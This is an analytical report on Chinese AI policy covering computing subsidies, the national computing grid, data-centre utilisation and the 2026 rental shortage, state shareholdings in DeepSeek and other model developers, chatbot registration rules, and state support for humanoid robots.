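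A computing subsidy can be cost-effective only when the costs of computing and data preparation are fairly low. Specifically, F + 2D must be below a certain threshold, where F is how steeply computing costs rise with more data and D is how steeply the firms' own costs of cleaning and preparing the data rise. When data is expensive to prepare, firms will not use much more of it just because computing has become cheaper, so the government pays largely for work they would have done anyway. When computing is very expensive, fine-tuning stays expensive even after the subsidy.

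As the government raises the rate from zero, the net benefit grows at first, then shrinks, and finally turns into a loss. Shanghai's combined rate of up to 100 percent is therefore harder to defend than its ordinary 30 percent.

The model cannot show whether any particular Chinese voucher pays for itself, because nobody has estimated F, D and the threshold for a real city. It also counts only the gains to consumers, leaving out what a young firm learns and the taxes it may later pay. In the model the subsidy goes to the seller of computing power, while most Chinese vouchers go to the buyer. Still, officials are most tempted to subsidise computing when it is expensive, which is when a subsidy is least likely to be worthwhile in the model.

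### Sending a job to spare capacity

The national computing network is also meant to lower costs, by putting idle chips to use. If a medical software company in Shanghai needed 64 chips for two days and a data centre in Gansu had 100 idle, the company would submit a request to the network stating the number of chips, the amount of memory and the deadline. The network would check a live inventory, choose the Gansu site, and send the program and data there. The site would run the job, return the finished model and bill the company for the hours used.

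Chen Yili, of a research academy under MIIT, described a national cloud service in June 2025. Users would state their needs without having to think about which chips they were using, Reuters reported.

China can already move some computing work between distant data centres. In a May 2026 test, China Telecom moved computing jobs from Lingang, on the coast near Shanghai, to a data centre more than 4,000 kilometres away in Karamay, Xinjiang. The Shanghai site's power load fell by 75 percent, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). But this was a favourable case, because a state carrier that controls the network can prepare both ends of such a transfer in advance.

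At that distance the round trip takes at least 40 milliseconds, which is too slow for work that needs the fastest responses. The programme had aimed for no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager at a server company told Reuters that many western sites had missed the target.

How long it takes to move data depends on the job. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 140 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. An operator can copy it to Xinjiang once and then answer requests there for months. A half-finished training run is harder to move, because the chips also hold intermediate values that can take up several times as much space as the model. The training data may be much larger still.

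Differences between chips are a bigger problem. If the company in Shanghai wrote its program for Nvidia chips, 100 idle Ascend chips in Gansu may be useless to it. The network can run the program on either type only if someone has already adapted it to both. The sites also differ in how they queue jobs, control access and measure use, and many lack the skilled staff to fix the resulting problems.

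Vouchers can also steer customers away from the cheapest provider. To accept Shenzhen's vouchers, a provider needs a legal base in the city and at least 300 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, roughly 300 H100s, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025). Jiangxi pays out its vouchers through its own provincial platform, under *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法*. A small site in Gansu might lose customers to providers that can take vouchers, even if it offers the best price in China.

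So far the network mainly catalogues computing resources. In July 2026 Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, said that a single database, updated in real time, covered about 70 percent of the country's computing resources. He expects the network to start coordinating jobs within companies or between partners over the next five years, but not to serve the public yet. Moving jobs freely between providers could take one or two decades, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

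Officials do not appear to have published the share of computing jobs that the network carries, but the number of users gives some idea. At the end of July 2025, the national platform had just over 1,000 registered business users and 100 providers, according to Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*. Ten provinces had connected by then, and all 31 provincial-level regions are due to be connected by 2028. Given Gao's timetable, if they meet that date, every province will probably be able to list its capacity under common standards, but most jobs will probably still run where their owners put them.

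### What the 20 to 30 percent measured

In July 2025 Reuters reported that utilisation at China's new data centres was around 20 to 30 percent, based on estimates from four people. Reuters did not specify whether utilisation meant racks with equipment, chips with a paying customer or chips doing calculations.

The share of racks filled, the share of chips rented and the share of time those chips are busy can be very different. Zheng Zheng, a deputy general manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that operators should measure each separately. For example, a site might fill 80 percent of its racks and rent out 70 percent of the chips in them to customers who keep those chips busy half the time. It could truthfully advertise 80 percent utilisation, although only 28 percent of its possible capacity would be in use (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5).

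In 2025, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration surveyed operators nationwide, asking for details as of 31 March that included their investment, the number of chips they had and the share that were Chinese. The survey measured use by the share of racks filled, according to Shanghai's notice, *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025). This would not have shown how much computing power sat idle, because a rack full of switched-off servers would count as filled.

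Other evidence does point to empty data centres. Reuters found in government procurement documents that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Local governments and their partners cancelled 11 projects in 2023, but more than 100 in the 18 months before the Reuters report. A person who worked with such centres said investors had built them expecting government offices and state-owned enterprises to become customers.

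Beijing responded by making approval harder. The NDRC tightened its checks on data centres planned after 20 March 2025 and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. It also planned to require projects to have a signed customer and a minimum level of use. *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian defence think tank, reports that the government restated that all data centres should reach at least 60 percent utilisation and ruled out new large ones in cities where existing sites run below 50 percent. The 60 percent goal had been part of the programme from the start, so the limit on new building is the stricter measure.

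Such a rule's effectiveness depends on how use is measured. If inspectors count filled racks, an operator can comply by installing old servers. Even an accurate measure of working chips can mislead. A site that is full for 12 hours a day and runs at 20 percent for the other 12 averages 60 percent, yet it may be turning customers away when it is full. The ban on new sites could also stop a developer from building a modern AI cluster because older storage centres in the same city are half empty.

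### The shortage of 2026

A year after the reports of empty data centres, customers were competing for chips. The monthly rent for an H100 server in the region around Beijing rose 48 percent, from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). A separate index supports the November figure. It put the equivalent of one H100 at 16.535 yuan an hour on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). At that price, eight chips cost about 96,600 yuan over a 730-hour month.

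This increase more than cancels out an ordinary voucher. A company that gets 30 percent off the new rent pays 67,200 yuan a month, more than the 65,000 it would have paid in June without a voucher. Shanghai would have had to raise its rate to over 32 percent to bring the price back to June's level. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, warned in 2024 that vouchers could help with cost but not scarcity.

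In a shortage, vouchers may push rents up, because customers with vouchers can bid more for the same chips. At their standard rates, one year's worth of the Shanghai, Shenzhen and E-Town computing vouchers could subsidise the rent on about 23,000 H100s. That is less than 1 percent of national AI capacity if the official total uses 16-bit precision. But if Xie is right that only 5 percent of supply is for rent, it is nearly a fifth of the rental market, which is enough to affect prices. The programmes were already running in June, though, so they are unlikely to explain much of the rise in rents since then.

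The size of the rental market is uncertain. CFi.CN puts it at 260 billion yuan for 2026. At November's price, that would rent 1.8 million H100s for a year, or more than two-thirds of China's AI capacity. This is incompatible with Xie's 5 percent. One figure probably covers services that the other leaves out.

Demand has grown faster than supply. Brokers' research cited by CFi.CN puts growth at 417 percent for Chinese demand and 128 percent for supply, and Xie also says demand is growing three times as fast. Both estimates come from people with a commercial interest in the boom, so the rents are better evidence. Supply from abroad has tightened as well. Downing found in November that Chinese companies were running short of Nvidia computing power from both of their sources, renting it overseas and buying the chips that the rules still allow.

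At the end of November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers over the previous few weeks. The surplus may be outside China. The American rule of 19 November made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, which could leave servers unsold in Southeast Asia while rents around Beijing stay high.

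### Idle chips next to scarce ones

Computing power can be in surplus and in shortage at the same time because one unit often cannot replace another. Fifty sites with 100 chips each are no use to a laboratory that needs 5,000 in one place for a training run. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) reported in July that agents and language models had caused a shortage of advanced capacity while some older and weaker chips sat idle. Liang attributed the idle capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and users.

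Some of the "empty" capacity has no chips in it. Chinese developers originally built many data centres to rent space to many small customers, which Everlyn and colleagues say is partly why vacancy is high today. MIIT counts capacity in standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts, but a server with eight H100s needs around 11 kilowatts with cooling, so an operator cannot simply put one into an old rack, even if the space is cheap.

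Chips that are scarce in the afternoon may also sit nearly idle at night, because office workers and shoppers use AI mostly during the day. Electricity companies handle similar swings in demand by charging less at night, but Zheng pointed out that computing power has no such pricing in China. A night discount could persuade companies to run training or data processing after midnight, and it would require no new cables or chips.

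Customers also struggle to find out what is available and at what price. Liu Xiaolei, an analyst at Shanghai Metals Market, which publishes the rental index, described a market with inconsistent hardware, scattered deals and hidden prices. The index may help a little, but rented servers are far less uniform than a commodity like copper.

Planning is mostly to blame for data centres being built in the wrong places. Zheng's summary was that places with cheap power lack customers, while places with customers lack power. Shaanxi was not part of any official hub, but it built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist. Guizhou was a hub and still has not made a profit from its data centres. Most of the 12.4 billion yuan of state investment that Reuters found for the first part of 2025 went to Xinjiang, which is also outside the eight hubs. Local officials seeking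 a share of a national programme seem to have done more damage than the choice of hub locations.

Planning explains much less of the shortage of advanced chips. American export controls and limited Chinese manufacturing would have kept them scarce even if officials had put every data centre in the right place, although Beijing's own import limits worsened the shortage. The 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024 was also small by the industry's standards, at less than a fifth of what Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the state money bought servers that would be useful to a start-up today, but it would not have met the demand of 2026 even if officials had spent all of it perfectly.

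The provincial electricity discounts for Chinese chips were meant to offset those chips' higher power use, and a year later customers were competing for servers. Both facts weigh against The Strategist's reading of the discounts as more evidence of weak demand.

Growing demand for inference may fill some of the idle sites, since inference does not need a giant cluster. But their owners cannot wait long, because the chips are aging. By 2028, when the last provinces are due to join the national platform, a chip from 2023 will be five years old, and customers may prefer to pay more for a newer one.

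## The state and the private companies that build leading models

Vouchers and scheduling platforms matter little to the companies that build China's best models. Alibaba trains its Qwen models on its own cloud, and ByteDance runs Doubao on servers it installs in leased data centres. DeepSeek started with roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips its parent company had bought before American export controls began. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax rent most of their computing power from commercial clouds. If the state directs these six companies, it has to do so mostly through ownership, contracts and rules.

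Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, argues that market competition has driven China's AI rise as much as the state has. Lin, a former CIA analyst, wants American sanctions to distinguish companies close to the Chinese state from those that are not. To judge how close a company is, Lin suggests looking beyond its shareholders to how much of its revenue comes from government contracts, whether its key people hold state or Party posts, and whether it makes something for the state that officials cannot get elsewhere.

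### What the state owns

| Company | Origin | Known state shareholding | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Internet company | 1 percent of a media subsidiary | Its own cloud |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Internet company | 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary, with a board seat | Its own servers in leased buildings |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | About 5 percent | Its own chips, with a large data centre reportedly on the way |
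| Moonshot (Kimi) | Start-up | Several state funds | Mostly rented |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Tsinghua University laboratory | Several city funds | Mostly rented |
| MiniMax | Start-up | No large state shareholder known | Mostly rented |

Zhipu is probably the closest of the six to the state. In March 2025 alone it took money from city investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, although it is based in Beijing. Lin describes provinces that want credit for the next DeepSeek and sometimes back companies based in other provinces. Zhipu also earned most of its 2024 revenue by installing models on customers' own servers, which suits government offices and state-owned enterprises. MiniMax is among the furthest from the state. It earns most of its revenue abroad, largely from consumer apps.

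Funds linked to the internet regulator bought 1 percent stakes in Alibaba and ByteDance subsidiaries that handle news, video and other media in 2021 and 2023. These "golden shares" can carry a board seat and a say over sensitive decisions. They give officials a way to influence what people see online, but there is no public evidence that either stake has changed the design or timing of a language model.

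The regulator has a more direct interest in some smaller developers. Its China Internet Investment Fund holds stakes in six developers of large models, including ModelBest and Shengshu, according to Sina's count. Because the regulator also decides whether a developer can release a model to the public, it has an obvious conflict of interest, though nobody seems to have shown that the fund's companies get approval faster.

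### Laboratories that train the founders

The state also runs its own AI laboratories. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed the founding of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in 2018. In June 2021 BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model that few people ever used. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That comparison overstates the difference between the models, because Wu Dao used only a fraction of its parameters for each token, while GPT-3 used all of them.

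The people who worked on Wu Dao mattered more than the model. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, was also a founder of Zhipu. Yang Zhilin, another contributor, started Moonshot in 2023. At BAAI, they gained experience with very large models before most Chinese companies were interested in them. BAAI does not deserve all the credit, since Yang also had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in the United States.

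BAAI now does a lot of work that helps other developers. Programmers around the world use its BGE models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning. BAAI also develops software that lets the same AI program run on different makes of chip, a capability the national computing network lacks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, publishes the open-weight InternLM models and trains doctoral students jointly with universities. It runs OpenCompass, a set of tests that Chinese developers use to compare models. In July 2023 it became one of the leaders of a national group on standards for large models, alongside Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and others. These roles give the laboratory some influence over how buyers judge models, including those from other developers.

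Neither laboratory now has general models of its own among China's best. The state seems to contribute to the frontier earlier, by training researchers and giving them a first chance to work at scale. State universities do even more of this, and most of DeepSeek's researchers studied at them.

### The rush of 2023

The success of ChatGPT prompted a rush to build language models in China, and at least 130 had appeared by mid-2023. Robin Li complained that they wasted computing power. If 130 developers had each had only 500 advanced chips, for example, each would have had less than a quarter of the number in the cluster that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Their combined 65,000 chips would have been enough for about 30 such clusters.

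Li had a stake in the complaint because Baidu had a leading model in 2023 and stood to gain if customers and chips went to fewer companies. A better reason to be careful with it is that DeepSeek, a hedge fund's side project, was one of that year's new entrants. If Beijing had given all the chips to a few national champions, it would probably have picked Baidu and Alibaba, and hardly anyone would have suggested DeepSeek.

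Competition reduced the number of Chinese companies building leading models in 2024. DeepSeek priced its V2 model far below its rivals that May, and ByteDance then cut the price of Doubao by 99 percent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Lin writes that these cuts severely weakened the middle of the market. Some companies survived by no longer trying to build the most advanced models. Baichuan moved towards medicine, and 01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025, well before Hangzhou's state-backed investors bought a stake in it.

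The state did not plan this shake-out and has had trouble limiting it. In 2025 Beijing began a campaign against "involution", meaning competition so fierce that it destroys everyone's profits. It told industries including AI to compete on quality instead of price. DeepSeek nevertheless announced in 2026 that it would permanently cut the price of V4-Pro, one of its newest models, by 75 percent.

### How DeepSeek came to take state money

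Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with funding from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). High-Flyer traded by computer, so it already had the chips and the people who knew how to program them. DeepSeek long refused outside capital because, according to Lin, it wanted to protect its global ambitions from Beijing.

The government was quick to recognise DeepSeek once its models did well. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. In February Liang had a prominent seat at Xi Jinping's symposium for private companies, along with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei.

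DeepSeek changed its mind about investors in 2026 because it needed money for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). In early June, Lin described advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the National AI Fund.

The National AI Fund did invest in DeepSeek, but it did not lead the round. Jiang (2026) reported two weeks later, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that Liang was leading it personally. Company records in July showed that the fund held about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek and that the other outside investors held 8.52 percent through a single partnership (东方财富网, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地*, 2026).

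Those records give a rough idea of how much each investor paid. At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, the partnership's 8.52 percent stake would have cost about 30 billion yuan, and the National AI Fund paid about 1 billion. Press reports put the whole round at about 50 billion. The remaining 19 billion or so presumably came from Liang, which would be about 19 times the contribution of the National AI Fund, the investor that was supposed to lead the round.

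DeepSeek raised about twice as much again in October. The Information obtained the details for *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and 东方财富网 summarised them in Chinese. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives the new valuation.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
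| Valuation afterwards | About 350 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| National AI Fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share of the money from state investors | 2 percent | 27 percent |

State investors therefore put about 28.5 billion yuan into the second round for roughly 4.6 percent of the company. Including what remains of the National AI Fund's first stake, the state's total holding is just under 5 percent. China Mobile was the largest state investor, putting in about 8 billion yuan, roughly the same as Citic Securities. China Telecom and China Life also invested.

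Liang gave up very little control in return. In the first round, every outside investor except the National AI Fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang held, give up its votes and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. The second round used a similar partnership, and Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages it. Outsiders now own about a quarter of DeepSeek, and Liang seems to control the votes on nearly all of it.

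DeepSeek could insist on these terms because far more investors wanted shares than could have them. According to people interviewed for 凤凰网's account, it vetted investors, gave them little information about the company and told those who asked for better terms that it would not negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

The National AI Fund's exemption is still useful because a direct shareholder in a Chinese limited company can inspect financial reports and ask to see the accounts, however small its stake. This gives the government formal access to financial information about DeepSeek, which publishes very little about itself. The fund does not have enough votes to decide which model DeepSeek builds next.

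### What a state investor can offer

According to Lin, DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors that could provide computing infrastructure to those that offered only capital, more because of scarcity than loyalty. The state telecoms carriers could provide such infrastructure. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) called computing power the central priority of the second round and mentioned reports that DeepSeek was building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Such a data centre depends on local officials for land and on a state-owned grid for electricity.

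But private investors can also supply computing power. Alibaba bought about 36 percent of Moonshot for around $800 million in 2024 and reportedly paid part of it in cloud credit. Tencent, DeepSeek's largest outside backer over the two rounds, also runs a cloud. Private investors cannot, however, offer connections inside the state, which decides who may import Nvidia chips and which companies list first on the mainland. DeepSeek hoped to file for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market before the end of 2026. No public document links its state investors to help with chip imports or a listing, but a company in DeepSeek's position would have strong reason to consider that possibility.

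State shareholders can also become customers and partners. China Mobile has a 26-billion-yuan fund for companies in its supply chain, and according to Sina, about 43 of the fund's 58 investments are in AI, quantum technology and robotics. In April 2025 China Mobile organised 21 of these companies into an "AI fleet" that supplies chips, models and applications, with iFlytek among the model developers. A company with a decent model and no customers could gain more from this arrangement than from the investment, but DeepSeek already had plenty of users.

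DeepSeek released V3, R1 and the April 2026 preview of V4 before it took any outside money, which makes it hard to credit state investment with the company's success.

Moonshot's case is similar. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026. 凤凰网 reported from company records that a fund connected to the national social security fund became a shareholder the same month. Sina's October tally also lists the National AI Fund as the leader of the financing round that Moonshot closed that month. According to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion. The money from this round arrived too late to pay for K3.

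State funds mostly invested in these two companies after the companies had already succeeded, though the money may well help to train the next generation of models.

### Rules that slow companies down

The state can also hinder private companies. The harshest example is the campaign against technology companies that began in late 2020. Ten days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators, Beijing stopped the $37 billion listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. It later fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. Singer and Sheehan think that China's lead in facial recognition encouraged officials to believe strict regulation would do little harm to technology.

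It is hard to name a model that the campaign delayed. BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0 during it, and Alibaba's researchers published a model with 10 trillion parameters the same year. Chinese companies were unprepared for ChatGPT in 2022, but so was Google, which Beijing was not fining. The campaign may have done more damage by scaring off investors, some of whom would have backed companies that were never founded.

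The registration of public models provides clearer evidence. The internet regulator's draft rules of April 2023 required companies to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer of a language model can do. After scholars and companies objected, the final version in July was easier to satisfy. A developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must assess the chatbot's security and send the results to the regulator, whose staff also test the model.

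To pass testing under a 2024 technical standard, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of questions. It must refuse to answer at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list, and no more than 5 percent of those on a second list of questions it should answer. The last rule stops developers from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics or history at all.

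Baidu launched Ernie Bot for invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until regulators issued the first approvals on 31 August, more than five months later. Baidu might have needed some of that time anyway. Regulators then registered services much faster, with 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The delay applied only to the public service. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so Baidu could keep training new versions while it waited.

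Singer and Sheehan suggest that the easing came partly because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan is less dangerous to the Party than a post that spreads to millions. Later rules required companies to label AI-generated content from September 2025, both visibly and in the file's metadata. There is no sign that this requirement delayed any model.

Controls on people are more worrying for research, but the evidence for them is thinner. Singer and Sheehan relay reports that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports because they might know state secrets, and that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screened investors before they could meet its leaders. Officials also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Nobody has linked these measures to a delay in releasing a model. Officials also reportedly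 told headhunters not to approach DeepSeek's staff, which may have helped the company at a time when others were offering millions to researchers at its rivals.

In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered Meta and Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, to undo Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, completed in December 2025. It was the first time Beijing had used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed acquisition, and it did so even though Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore. The order did not delay a frontier model, because Manus built its agents on other companies' models. But it could lead other founders to leave China earlier, before they have built anything Beijing could review.

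The most serious delay that anyone has linked to Chinese officials came from industrial policy. Officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips, and the failed attempt reportedly set the company back by months, though the chips were only one of the reported causes of the delay.

### What open-weight releases can prove

The progress of Chinese developers in recent years is evidence against the common argument that a government as controlling as China's must stifle research. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the largest open-weight model in the world, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi完成F轮超35亿美元融资，投后估值涨至350亿美元*, and its performance approached that of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lin cites a study in which Chinese open-weight models made up 17.1 percent of global model downloads, compared with 15.9 percent for American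 ones. Chinese models reached 41 percent on Hugging Face in March 2026. That figure must come from a different count or a later period, but both figures put China ahead.

Lin's other popular figure, that roughly 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models, is much less reliable. It seems to come from a venture capitalist's remark about start-ups that already used open models, a far smaller group.

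Developers also had commercial reasons to release their models' weights. Lin argues that companies short of chips and in a price war did so because it won them users without the cost of serving every request themselves. Beijing did not have to order these releases, but it did have to tolerate them. A government determined to control every answer would not let companies publish models that anyone abroad can download and retrain to discuss Tiananmen.

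American critics question how much of the research is original. Lin accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, or training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. A White House official has also accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. If the accusations are right, some of the progress depended on work done elsewhere. But distillation alone does not explain DeepSeek's published methods for cutting the cost of training and inference, which developers outside China have copied.

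The release record is decent evidence that political control does not make frontier research impossible. It is weaker evidence that control does no harm, because most of the rules apply to public chatbots rather than to research in the laboratories. Passport checks and blocked deals do apply directly to researchers and founders, but these measures are recent. If people respond by building their careers in another country, the effect on downloads of Chinese models will not be visible for several years.

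## State support for humanoid robots

State investors backed DeepSeek and Moonshot after those companies had succeeded, but they backed humanoid robots before there was much of a market. A humanoid is a robot with roughly human proportions, and is the best-known form of embodied AI. MIIT named humanoids a priority in November 2023. Unitree, a Hangzhou company, shipped nine humanoids that year and led the world in shipments two years later.

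### The parts of a humanoid

Electric motors move the joints. A small motor spins fast but with little turning force, so engineers add a reducer, a compact set of gears that lowers the speed and raises the turning force. With a 30:1 reducer, a motor that spins at 3,000 revolutions a minute with a turning force of 1 newton-metre turns the joint at 100 revolutions a minute with nearly 30 newton-metres. That could hold up about 6 kilograms at the end of a half-metre arm, if the arm weighed nothing.

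Chinese engineers divide the software into a "cerebellum", which keeps the robot balanced and coordinates its joints, and a "brain", which interprets the surroundings and decides what to do. Developers can train the cerebellum largely in simulation, where a virtual robot can fall millions of times without damaging any hardware. The brain is harder to train because friction, soft materials and slipping objects are difficult to simulate. Developers need recordings of real robots handling objects, which are far scarcer online than text.

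| Part | What it does | Supply in China |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and reducers | Move the joints | Unitree makes its own motors; Leaderdrive and others sell reducers |
| Sensors | Measure distances, joint angles and forces | Hesai and RoboSense make lidar, which measures distance by laser |
| Battery | Powers the robot | The electric-vehicle industry supplies cells |
| Computing chip | Runs the software on board | Chinese chips exist, but leading makers still use Nvidia's |
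| Motion control ("cerebellum") | Balance and coordination | A Chinese strength |
| General model ("brain") | Interprets a scene and chooses actions | Still in testing worldwide |
| Movement data | Trains the general model | Companies and state-backed centres record it |

*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's claim that the country now makes everything from key chips to complete machines. The claim is fair for the robots' bodies. Unitree told investors that it develops and makes more than 90 percent of its core components itself, China Daily reported. But in June 2026 Nvidia announced a joint humanoid with Unitree, in which Nvidia would supply the brain and Unitree the body, according to 虎嗅网's *宇树科技IPO过会，哪些大佬赢麻了* (2026).

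### From a ministry guideline to 150 manufacturers

In November 2023, MIIT issued guidelines calling for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025 and an advanced level by world standards by 2027, Dang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The ministry also wanted two or three globally influential companies and two or three industrial clusters by 2025, according to China Daily. Within days, a group of robot, component and AI model companies registered a humanoid innovation centre in Beijing E-Town to develop shared hardware and an open-source operating system (Xinhua, *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center*, 2023).

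Provinces and cities followed with their own action plans and funds. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence Industry* (2025) cites the national AI+ initiative and aims to make the city a "globally influential hub". In March 2026 the 15th Five-Year Plan put embodied AI on the same level as quantum technology, 6G and nuclear fusion. Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, points to the plan's new mechanisms for such industries, including large demonstration programmes, testing bases and ways for the state to share investors' risk.

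Investors had begun funding embodied-AI start-ups before the plan. Leia Wang counts 610 funding rounds worth about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, and more than 150 manufacturers that entered the market within two years. *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事* (陈, 2026) reports that the data company IT Juzi found only 333 rounds worth 40.6 billion yuan in the whole of 2025. The two counts must define embodied AI differently. IT Juzi's is more useful for the trend because it also gives 16 rounds for 2023 and 105 for 2024. Neither count separates state money from private money, so it is unclear how much of the capital that followed the government's signal came from the government itself.

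### Public purchases

The state also buys humanoid robots. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents and found that state purchases of humanoids and related technology rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024. The 2024 total was about twice what Unitree earned from humanoids that year, so public buyers made up a substantial part of a very small market.

In July 2025 a subsidiary of the state-owned company China Mobile awarded contracts worth 124 million yuan, about 78 million to the Shanghai company AgiBot and 46 million to Unitree. The Unitree contract equals about 5 percent of the company's humanoid revenue for 2025. According to the technology site Zhidongxi, a China Mobile fund also owns shares in Unitree, so China Mobile had an interest in its supplier's success.

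UBTECH, a Shenzhen maker of full-size humanoids, seems to depend more on public projects. In November 2025 it won a 264 million yuan contract for robots in Guangxi, including some work at border crossings, and a 159 million yuan contract for a data-collection centre in Zigong, Sichuan. The two contracts equal about half of the 820 million yuan that UBTECH earned from full-size humanoids in 2025, although some deliveries may fall in later years. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that UBTECH lists data centres for embodied AI, carmakers and logistics companies among its sources of orders.

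### Centres that record movement

At such a centre, an operator wears a headset or holds controllers, and the robot copies the operator's movements. The operator may fold the same shirt a hundred times. A computer stores the camera images, joint angles and commands from each attempt. Developers use this data to train a model to predict the robot's next movement from its camera images.

When Reuters visited AgiBot's Shanghai site in 2025, it had about 100 robots and 200 operators and ran 17 hours a day. The city provided the building rent-free. AgiBot has published a dataset of about a million recorded attempts, totalling just under 3,000 hours, which may be used for research but not commercially. The site's 100 robots could record that much in two days if they recorded continuously. Operators spend much of their time resetting objects and discarding bad attempts, but AgiBot has probably also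 kept a great deal of data for itself.

A separate innovation centre, backed by national and local government, opened a training site in Shanghai in January 2025 with more than 100 robots from over ten makers. Using robots from different makers is useful because recordings from one robot do not transfer perfectly to another with longer arms or different hands. If the industry's more than 150 manufacturers each collected their own data, they could all record the same tasks and still lack enough data for any single robot.

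State-backed centres can reduce this waste if they share their recordings and use common formats. They have contributed little so far to the success of Unitree, the market leader. The company stated in its August 2026 listing document that it had not yet collected real-world data or trained robots in factories on a large scale.

### Test sites and standards

Few small companies can afford a laboratory to test whether their robots are safe near people or survive thousands of hours of use. Beijing has a national platform for inspecting and testing robots, and the 15th Five-Year Plan provides for more testing bases. The plan also supports "sandbox" regulation, in which officials relax rules within a limited area. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina forum that this approach helped driverless taxis spread to more than 20 Chinese cities.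 Sandboxes may help less with humanoids in factories, where the owner already controls who enters and the law is a smaller obstacle than the technology.

Common technical standards would let customers compare robots on the same test and let suppliers sell the same joint to several manufacturers. In April 2025 officials approved work on China's first national standards for humanoids, covering perception, planning, motion control and task execution, according to the Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). Companies in Beijing E-Town had a large part in the effort. Their involvement brings in practical knowledge but also gives them a chance to write their own designs into the rules.

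### Unitree from seed money to the stock market

Unitree was worth around 10 million yuan after its seed round in 2016, and for years it mainly sold four-legged robots. Soon after MIIT's 2023 guidelines, it raised nearly 1 billion yuan from investors including the state-owned Shenzhen Capital Group, the China Internet Investment Fund and the delivery company Meituan. Robot and technology funds from Beijing and Shanghai joined later, as did Tencent, Alibaba and the carmaker Geely. Caixin (2026) put Unitree's value at 12.7 billion yuan in the company's June 2025 round.

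Private companies still held the largest outside stakes. Meituan's group owned 9.65 percent before the listing and the venture firm HongShan about 7.1 percent. The founder, Wang Xingxing, controls about 65 percent of the votes.

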